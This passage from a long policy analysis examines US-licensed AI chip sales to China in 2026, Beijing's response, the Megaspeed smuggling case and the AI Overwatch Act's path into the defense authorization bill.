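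Nvidia replied that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". It added that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Commerce said it had followed the January rule, which imposes "significant additional" security requirements, and BIS said several agencies take part in its decisions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought the records showed some restraint, because Commerce had approved about one chip in four.

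That ratio is weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. Companies that expect a limit have a reason to ask for more than they need, and several suppliers may apply to serve the same customer. A flat allowance of 75,000 chips could also produce a low approval rate, even if no one looked closely at the buyers. BIS also gave Congress information on its denials, and the reasons for them would be better evidence.

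### How the sales compare with China's own output

When BIS issued its rule in January, analysts tried to work out how many chips it would let into China. The main limit is half of what American customers have received of the same chip, measured in TPP, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes. Every H200 has the same TPP, so this limit allows China up to half as many H200s as American customers have received.

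Janet Egan and James Sanders (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s in all, and assumed that Americans had bought 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million. They took half of that, 850,000, and added AMD's chips, which brought the total to the computing power of nearly 900,000 H200s. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made a similar calculation and arrived at 890,000.

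The result depends heavily on the share of H200s that Americans are assumed to have bought. If it was 70 percent, Nvidia could send China only 700,000. Saif Khan, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, gave a much higher figure of about 2 million chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. Under the 50 percent limit, Nvidia could export that many only if Americans bought about 4 million, twice the number of H200s that CNAS thought it had sold worldwide.

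The 879,868 chips that Commerce approved come very close to the CNAS and IAPS estimates, but partly by coincidence. CNAS allowed for AMD chips equivalent to fewer than 50,000 H200s, while Commerce approved at least 300,000 AMD chips. Either AMD had sold many more chips in the United States than CNAS assumed, or Commerce approved more than the limit would let AMD ship.

The CNAS estimate is roughly twice China's expected output for 2026, so that output would equal about 450,000 H200s. *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, reports that Huawei planned to ship 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips that year. The two figures are consistent if a 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H200 and Huawei makes nearly all of China's AI chips.

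Actual sales were far lower than the limit. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, which is about 80,000 chips if each cost $29,000. That price is based on an IAPS estimate of tariff revenue. *Regulations and Implications of Selling Nvidia's H200 Chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the estimate that the 25 percent tariff would raise $6.5 billion. If that covers 890,000 chips, they would cost $26 billion, or about $29,000 each.

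The table adds different levels of sales to Chinese output of 450,000.

| H200s or equivalents sold to China | What the number represents | Increase over Chinese output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Nvidia's licensed sales from late July to late October 2026, estimated from revenue | 18% |
| 200,000 | Upper end of what Beijing was reportedly willing to let in | 44% |
| 900,000 | CNAS's estimate of the January limit | 200% |
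| 2,000,000 | Khan's estimate of the January limit | 444% |

American chip sales at the limit would have tripled the computing power that China could add in 2026. This is the strongest evidence for Mast's claim that the sales could change the military and technological balance. It also counts against the administration's point that the H200 is an old chip, since 900,000 of them would help a country that can make only half that number of equivalent chips itself.

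The comparison somewhat overstates how large the sales would be over time. The January limit is cumulative, not yearly. CNAS found that American purchases of the H200 had largely leveled off by early 2025, when buyers moved to newer chips, so the limit would hardly rise. China could receive the 900,000 only once, while its factories would produce more chips every year.

### How Beijing responded to the H200

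Chinese companies needed Beijing's permission as well as Washington's to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. When Trump approved the sales in December 2025, Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about 10 companies to buy the chip, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

In July, the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing would let companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, to train AI models. Beijing wanted the companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

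This is close to the worst outcome for Sacks's theory. Beijing was accepting American chips for training AI models, where it most needed help, and keeping much of the rest of the market for Huawei.

AsiaOne also reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $29,000 each, the chips would be worth about $17 billion, seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. The license records also cover at most 580,000 Nvidia chips, excluding AMD's 300,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the chips as sales, or the stockpile may be smaller than the two people thought.

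On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company's forecast included no more licensed sales to China. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing's limits are one possible reason. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said the limits had kept sales low. But they do not easily explain why Nvidia stopped completely after a quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion worth of chips. In its previous results, Nvidia had told investors to assume no revenue from data center chips in China, so sales beat its forecast.

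Political pressure fits the timing better. Huang had resigned the week before the halt, during an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia's chips, and Commerce had issued its rule on overseas data centers the day before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that on the day of the halt Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In April, Huang had called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Seven months later Nvidia gave up its licensed H200 sales there, although neither Congress nor Commerce had ordered it to.

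### Did the sales make China dependent?

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion. This demand is the best evidence for the view that Chinese AI companies still depend on American chips.

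The Chinese government can overrule the companies' preferences, so chip sales would give Washington leverage only if Beijing found the chips hard to do without. Beijing could have imported hundreds of thousands of H200s but chose to accept a shortage. AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Khawam, thought China wanted to become self-sufficient while "getting the best possible chip in the meantime". McGuire thought Beijing's refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better terms. On either account, Beijing was trying to avoid the dependence that Sacks hoped to create.

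*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favors many of the sales, argues that China would rather have its companies buy Chinese chips even if they are worse, and concludes that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted". This is a good argument that a ban helps Huawei. But the same preference gave Beijing a reason to keep Nvidia out after the ban ended, which it largely did.

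### Did Huawei gain or lose ground?

Bernstein's projection for 2026 shows Huawei gaining market share at Nvidia's expense. But market share is a poor guide to Huawei's strength, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells fewer chips, even if Huawei sells the same number.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview on Huawei's prospects, McGuire argued that the number of chips Huawei can make matters more than the number it can link together. He said that putting 15,000 chips in one system gives little advantage to a company that can make only four such systems. He also acknowledged "fierce debate" about how many chips Huawei can produce.

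Sacks's argument that selling H200s takes customers from Huawei depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Huawei can make 600,000 chips a year and Chinese companies want 2 million. If Nvidia sells them 500,000 H200s, Huawei will still sell every chip it makes, and China will have 500,000 more chips. Nvidia would start to displace Huawei only if the supply of chips caught up with demand or Huawei had to cut its prices to compete.

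The tripling of H200 prices suggests that China was still far from that point in late 2026. In the short run, then, the chips Nvidia sold mostly added to China's computing power. Sacks's argument could still hold over a longer period. Engineers who build their models with Nvidia's software may be slow to switch to Huawei's, and a company that expects to buy from Nvidia next year may invest less in helping Huawei improve. The 2026 sales were too small and brief to test this.

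Both sides can cite the low H200 shipments to China, which Rasgon called "a rounding error". A defender of the policy can say that so few chips did little for the Chinese military. Mast can answer that they also brought in little money and did not weaken Huawei, so the United States gave up a security principle for almost nothing. The low numbers are better evidence against Sacks's promised benefits than against Mast's warnings. Washington allowed the sales that Sacks said would bring those benefits, but most of the chips never reached China, so Mast's warnings about what large numbers of them would do there remain largely untested.

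Direct sales also don't account for all the American computing power that Chinese companies use. Until November 2026, these companies could rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described such remote access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train its models on American hardware without importing any H200s.

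### What the United States gains and gives up

The financial gain for the US government is small. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in about $600 million. Even the $6.5 billion that IAPS expected from sales at the limit would equal only 0.13 percent of US tax revenue. Nvidia, its shareholders, and its American suppliers and employees gain more.

The sales can also leave American companies with less computing power. The H200 uses the same kind of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell chips such as the B200, and that memory has been in short supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

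This calculation assumes that memory makers cannot increase production at all. If they can, or if Nvidia sells H200s that it has already made, the loss is smaller. If another part limits Blackwell production, freeing the memory would not produce more B200s. But if the assumption holds and 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, their memory could have gone into 450,000 B200s. In that case, the policy delayed American computing power in order to build chips that are currently unused. The exporters' certifications on American supply were supposed to prevent such a delay.

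### Can anyone enforce the conditions?

Critics doubted the safeguards from the start. CNAS pointed out that chips are hard to track inside China and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. The Institute for Security and Technology judged the license terms hard to audit and enforce. Khan expected particular trouble with the rules on screening cloud customers.

Resale of chips would be easier to detect than remote use by the military. An inspector could count the chips in a Tencent data center, if the Chinese authorities allowed the visit, to check whether Tencent had resold any. The count would not show who had used the chips, because a military laboratory could send its work over the internet under another name. To detect that, the inspector would need Tencent's records and a reason to trust them.

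The Commerce Department's threat to refuse further licenses works best when a buyer expects to need more American chips, but it is weak if the buyer's own government may stop the next shipment anyway, as Beijing did through most of 2026.

McGuire concludes that the United States should not sell China any AI chips. In a January analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, he called the new rule "strategically incoherent". He argued that applying it faithfully would require Commerce to block most or all exports, because so few Chinese buyers could meet the conditions, while applying it loosely would address none of the dangers the rule describes. Khawam quotes him as saying that no policy can be permissive, practical and enforceable and still protect national security.

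The license records are a partial test of this dilemma. Commerce approved some exports but not all, which a defender could cite as proof of a middle way. But it cleared Tencent, whose military ties the Pentagon had already declared, and probably Maginfra. Those approvals look more like the loose application McGuire predicted.

A complete ban would make violations easier to identify. Under the January rule, the legality of an H200 in a Chinese data center depends on who uses it and for what, whereas under a ban any newly exported H200 there would be evidence of a violation. But American companies would lose the revenue, the president would have nothing to offer Beijing in a negotiation over chips, and Huawei would face no legal competition from America. McGuire accepts these disadvantages because he thinks they matter less to the United States than keeping China short of computing power.

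### What the smuggling cases show

The Megaspeed case shows how a ban can fail. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware around 2025 that people might be smuggling some Nvidia chips into China. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting them, but he gave no number. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) called his answers "evasive and noncommittal".

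McGuire's account, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, begins in October 2023, when Commerce barred sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centers were. About three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centers, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then promised to be a major customer, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no license because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

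In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, of supplying it. Companies could sell to Aivres without a license because US controls did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not be responsible for where his customers resold them. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

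The case shows that paperwork can hide who a buyer is, though not that a licensed buyer in China would break its promises, since these chips moved without licenses. The suspicions about Maginfra and New Matrix suggest that buyers can also hide their identity inside the licensing system. Mast's bill would not remove this weakness. It requires a license when a company's ultimate parent is in China, but officials can apply that test only if they know who the parent is.

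The case is also a problem for McGuire's ban, because it happened under rules that already forbade sales to Chinese companies. Supporters of licensed sales can add that a legal supply gives buyers less reason to smuggle. That may be true of the H200, but it is unlikely to be true of Blackwell, which sellers in China were offering at more than 20 million yuan a server, over three times the price of an H200 server. Smugglers will still have a market as long as Washington withholds the best chips.

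Both a ban and a licensing system therefore depend on controlling the routes through other countries. The rule that Commerce issued on November 16 requires licenses for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also stops Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power on chips they are not allowed to buy. McGuire welcomed the rule, but BIS will have to judge many more buyers, and the license records already give reason to doubt how closely it examined Chinese buyers.

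### What the gap between AI models can show

Mast and Sacks both appeal to the American lead in AI, which people usually measure by how many months Chinese models trail the best American ones. Sacks put the gap at six to nine months in June 2026. Such an estimate can show whether China is close behind, but not how much of the gap is due to chip limits.

A six-month gap could mean that the limits on chip sales work, and that China would have caught up without them. It could also mean that the limits do little, because China would be six months behind anyway for lack of experience or data. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how Chinese models would have developed with unlimited chips, which no one can observe.

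The gap in models can also be much smaller than the gap in computing power. Suppose American companies quadruple the computing power they use to train their best models each year. A Chinese company with a quarter as much would then be a year behind if nothing else differed. If its models are only six months behind, it may have found more efficient methods, learned from American models, or rented or smuggled chips that do not appear in the official figures. Only the first two explanations would suggest that chip limits matter less than Mast thinks. The third would suggest that the company had gotten around the limits.

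Companies need months to install chips, train a model and release it, so models released in late 2026 are weak evidence of the effect of H200s that reached China that autumn. Comparing released models also doesn't measure how many people each country can serve with them. A Chinese company might match an American model on a test but lack the chips to run its own for millions of users or an army.

Chinese developers such as Alibaba's Lin Junyang have blamed the shortage of computing power. Their testimony is more direct evidence of the cause, although their companies had a reason to stress the shortage. Chinese buyers have also turned to intermediaries for chips and driven up the price of H200 servers, which is good evidence that more chips would help them but doesn't show how many months they would gain.

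## How the bill reached the annual defense bill

Mast's bill was still unlikely to become law after the 42–2 committee vote in January. House leaders could block it by not scheduling a vote, and the Senate had no matching bill. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the measure was likely to cause a rift with the administration. The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026) said Trump would probably veto it, so on its own the bill might have needed two-thirds of both chambers. Its supporters spent the rest of the year trying to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which is much harder for a president to veto.

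### The Senate companion

Senators who wanted tighter limits already had a stricter bill than Mast's in January. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025. It would make the Commerce Department deny licenses to export advanced chips to China for 30 months. That would effectively block H200 sales, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026).

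Elizabeth Warren told reporters on February 10 that she and Jim Banks would introduce their own bill, Axios reported. They introduced it on April 30 as S. 4456, with the same short title as Mast's bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Its original sponsors were Republicans Banks, Ricketts and Tom Cotton and Democrats Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. By joining, Ricketts accepted a milder rule for the H200 than the one in his own bill, since S. 4456 would let Commerce license the chip after a 30-day wait.

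S. 4456 is almost identical to the amendment Mast wrote for the House defense bill in June. Both use the same thresholds for covered and restricted chips and lock them for 24 months after the administration's strategy reaches Congress. Both also add a fourth certification to the three in Mast's original bill. Commerce would have to certify that a license "will not adversely impact the national security of the United States", which makes officials accountable for the sale as a whole.

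The main difference is that Mast's amendment provides for a joint resolution to block a sale, while S. 4456 only makes Commerce wait. Congress can pass a law against a sale even without such a provision, so the difference matters less than it seems to. Under Mast's amendment, a resolution could name the buyer and give the number and technical specifications of the chips, but it could not disclose other licensing information, such as the conditions of the sale.

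S. 4456 went to the Senate Banking Committee, chaired by Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. Six weeks later, the committee was still considering whether to mark up the export control proposals. In testimony on June 11, Feith (2026) called them "a historic package of bills" and urged senators to use a "rare legislative opportunity." Opponents of the bill still had the advantage, because they only needed Scott and the House leaders to do nothing.

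### The House defense bill

On June 27 Mast submitted the text of his bill as an amendment to H.R. 8800, the House version of the defense bill. He added a requirement that the Pentagon report to Congress within 180 days, and then every year, on how China's armed forces use AI, including how they exploit access to American and allied chips. These reports might provide evidence for his claim that chips sold for civilian use also serve the military.

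The amendment would also require the administration's strategy to address the factual dispute with Sacks. Under the House text, the strategy must assess how many AI chips China makes in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, compare that with American and allied production, and analyze what China could do in AI with only its own chips.

The House appears to have passed its defense bill without the AI Overwatch Act or chip security requirements. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the amendments for floor debate, has two entries under Mast's name. One would lift a limit on payment for unused military leave, and the other would order a study of service members' workload. Bill Huizenga had also proposed an amendment, available from the House Rules Committee, to require security features on exported chips, but the entry under his name concerns the transfer of missile technology to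 Australia and Britain.

The House passed the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, mainly along party lines, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). Mast could not get his measure into the bill, although 42 of the 45 members present in his committee had supported it. The measure could be left out without a House vote because the Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may consider.

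### The Senate package

The bill gained its first real advantage in the Senate, where senior senators added it to the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, S. 4784 (Congressional Record, 2026). The news broke on July 14. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble, usually after clearing them with colleagues. This one also included the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track AI chips abroad to catch smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

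*Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, called the package "a big win for China hawks". In *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Rocco welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had backed Mast's bill from the start. Opponents now had to persuade someone to remove the measure, because they could no longer win by waiting.

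Banks announced prematurely that he had "secured" the bill's inclusion in the NDAA. On the day the news broke, Democrats voted against beginning debate on the defense bill because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. Three months later, the full Senate had apparently still not passed it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with a text that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

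The GAIN AI Act had also set a discouraging precedent in 2025. The full Senate passed it as part of a defense bill, which was further than the AI Overwatch Act had gotten, but negotiators dropped it in December.

Republican leaders would now probably need Democratic votes to pass a final defense bill, which worked in the AI Overwatch Act's favor. The House had passed its version of the defense bill with almost no votes to spare, and Democrats had shown that they could hold up the Senate's. The chip measures were among the few contested items that senior members of both parties wanted.

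### How the text changed

The Senate's version differs from the one Mast's committee approved. The table compares Mast's June amendment, which closely follows the committee's text, with two descriptions of the defense-bill version. One is a July summary from Senator Jim Banks's office, and the other is Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, a December account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

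| | Mast's June amendment | Defense-bill version, as described in July and December |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Commerce must deny every license; the ban has no end date, and Commerce cannot change the thresholds for 24 months after the strategy | Ban of at least 18 months |
| Chips such as the H200 | Certifications and a 30-day wait; Congress can block the sale by joint resolution | Certifications; Congress has 30 days to block the license |
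| What Commerce certifies about the buyer | It has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military or security services, even indirectly | The sale does not violate existing controls on users and uses |
| What Commerce certifies about supply | No harm to the availability of chips or major parts for Americans | No harm to US supply and no diversion of global chipmaking capacity |
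| Remote access | No certification | Commerce certifies that the sale will not help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely; a further provision covers Chinese use of data centers abroad |

The 30-day review seems to have survived. Banks's summary does not mention it, but Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for chips below the Blackwell class. Faisal does not explain how Congress would block a license, but it would still need to pass a law with enough support to override a veto.

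The certification about the buyer may have changed the most. Commerce could hardly sign Mast's version for Tencent, because the company is on the Pentagon's list. According to Banks's summary, Commerce would only have to certify that a sale would not violate "existing end user or use controls". Commerce has already approved sales to Tencent under those controls, so it could presumably certify new ones.

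Banks's summary also leaves out the strict certification about the American lead in installed computing power, though a short summary may omit provisions that are in the bill. If the bill does make these changes, the review would be easier for an administration to complete and would stop fewer sales. The new wording is closer to the Commerce Department's January rule on the H200, whose controls Banks said the bill would write into law.

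### Eighteen months instead of two years

The shorter ban could determine whether Trump can allow Blackwell chip sales to China before his term ends on January 20, 2029. If he signs the defense bill on December 31, 2026, when Commerce could first relax the ban depends on the ban's length and on whether that length is counted from his signature or from the delivery of the strategy, which might come six months later.

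| Length of the ban | Clock starts December 31, 2026 | Clock starts June 30, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | June 30, 2028 | December 30, 2028 |
| 24 months | December 31, 2028 | June 30, 2029 |

An 18-month ban that starts immediately would leave Trump almost seven months in office to approve sales. The 24-month lock in Mast's text, which starts only when the strategy arrives, would leave him three weeks at most. This seemingly small change therefore gives the White House something valuable.

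It is unclear what happens after the 18 months. In Mast's text, the ban continues until Commerce raises the thresholds. Banks's summary says the bill affirms Trump's policy against exporting the most advanced chips and "extends it for 18 months", which sounds more like a ban that expires. If it does expire, Commerce could resume deciding on Blackwell licenses under its own rules, without changing the law or the thresholds. The phrase "at least 18 months" in Faisal's account fits either reading.

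The SAFE Chips Act would have denied licenses for 30 months, and it also covered the H200. Supporters of strict limits have therefore given up a lot since December 2025 for a better chance of passing some limits.

### Remote access

Mast's amendment does not require a license for renting out chips over the internet. The defense-bill version addresses two forms of such remote access.

The certification in Banks's summary applies to chips that Commerce allows a company to sell. Before licensing H200s for Alibaba, for example, Commerce would have to certify that the sale would not help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely. That claim would be as hard to verify as the similar conditions in the January rule.

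The other provision, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania backed, covers Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in data centers outside China. These chips never enter China, so neither the Blackwell ban nor the review of H200 sales would apply to them.

The Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November without a new law. A law would still matter, because this administration or a later one could withdraw the rule as easily as the department issued it.

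### The White House position

In mid-July the administration had not publicly given its views on the three chip bills, according to the report that Banks's office reposted. By late August, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the bills faced opposition from the White House and the technology industry. That is the clearest report of the White House's position, though it names no official and gives no reason.

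Chalfant reported that three conservative groups (American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action) had sent a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to make sure the final defense bill included the "urgently needed" measures. The groups wrote to House leaders because the House version lacked the measures. Their letter also made it harder to present the AI Overwatch Act as a Democratic plot, as several January posts on X had done.

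The White House opposed the bills, and Nvidia lobbied against them in September. The same alliance had defeated the GAIN AI Act.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is an argument against the new review of H200 sales, but not against a ban on Blackwell chips, which Trump himself had refused to sell to China.

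### The reports about Alice Huang

In November 2026, news reports described a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese intelligence agent and former executive of the Singapore chip buyer Megaspeed. The allegation about Alice Huang, even if true, does not show that Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence work or helped anyone smuggle chips.

The consequences of the scandal are better established. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November. On November 16, Commerce released a rule that Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the "first policy response" to the scandal. Three days later Mast published the license records. By November 30 Huang had his job back and was preparing to testify to the Senate, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille,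 2026). Nvidia said that day that it would require many of its cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can track chips for government audits.

Senators had added the bill to the defense package four months before the scandal, but the scandal probably made it harder to remove. In 2025, a senator who dropped chip limits at Nvidia's request could say he was protecting a successful American company. After the reports, he would have been doing a favor for a company at the center of a smuggling investigation. Nvidia had also stopped selling H200s to China, so it could no longer argue that the review would endanger large current sales.

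Opponents continued to resist the chip limits. On November 17, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for a defense bill without them, which he presented as a way to protect American technology without harming the chip industry. A fair objection to the procedure is also that members who support the defense bill but dislike the chip measures would be unable to vote on them separately. However, opponents had used similar methods when they kept the measure from a House vote and negotiated the GAIN AI Act away in private.

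### Scott's approval and the status on December 4

The last approval the measures needed was Tim Scott's. Negotiators on the defense bill generally do not add a measure from another committee's area if that committee's chairman objects. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, Faisal reported.

Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico, which reported that he had signaled his support "for the first time" and called this "a significant endorsement". Huang had to answer the committee's questions on television, exactly a year after he met privately with its Republicans. Banks used his turn to complain that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

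Scott did not say how much the scandal had influenced him. He may have been ready to agree anyway once the leaders of both chambers had. But other Republicans were also becoming more willing to confront the administration over Nvidia. Political Wire reported in a headline the same day that Cotton would push an investigation of the company even if it implicated Trump.

As of December 4, 2026, the AI Overwatch Act was not law. The leaders had agreed to include it in the final defense bill but had not yet published the text, which Bloomberg expected as soon as that week. They could still change or remove the chip provisions before publishing it. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill, and Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

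Faisal's account of the agreement mentions no veto threat. To stop the chip measures now, Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill, including its provisions for the armed forces during a war. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. In 2026 the House version passed by only four votes, so Congress could not count on such margins again, although a compromise between the parties would probably attract more support.
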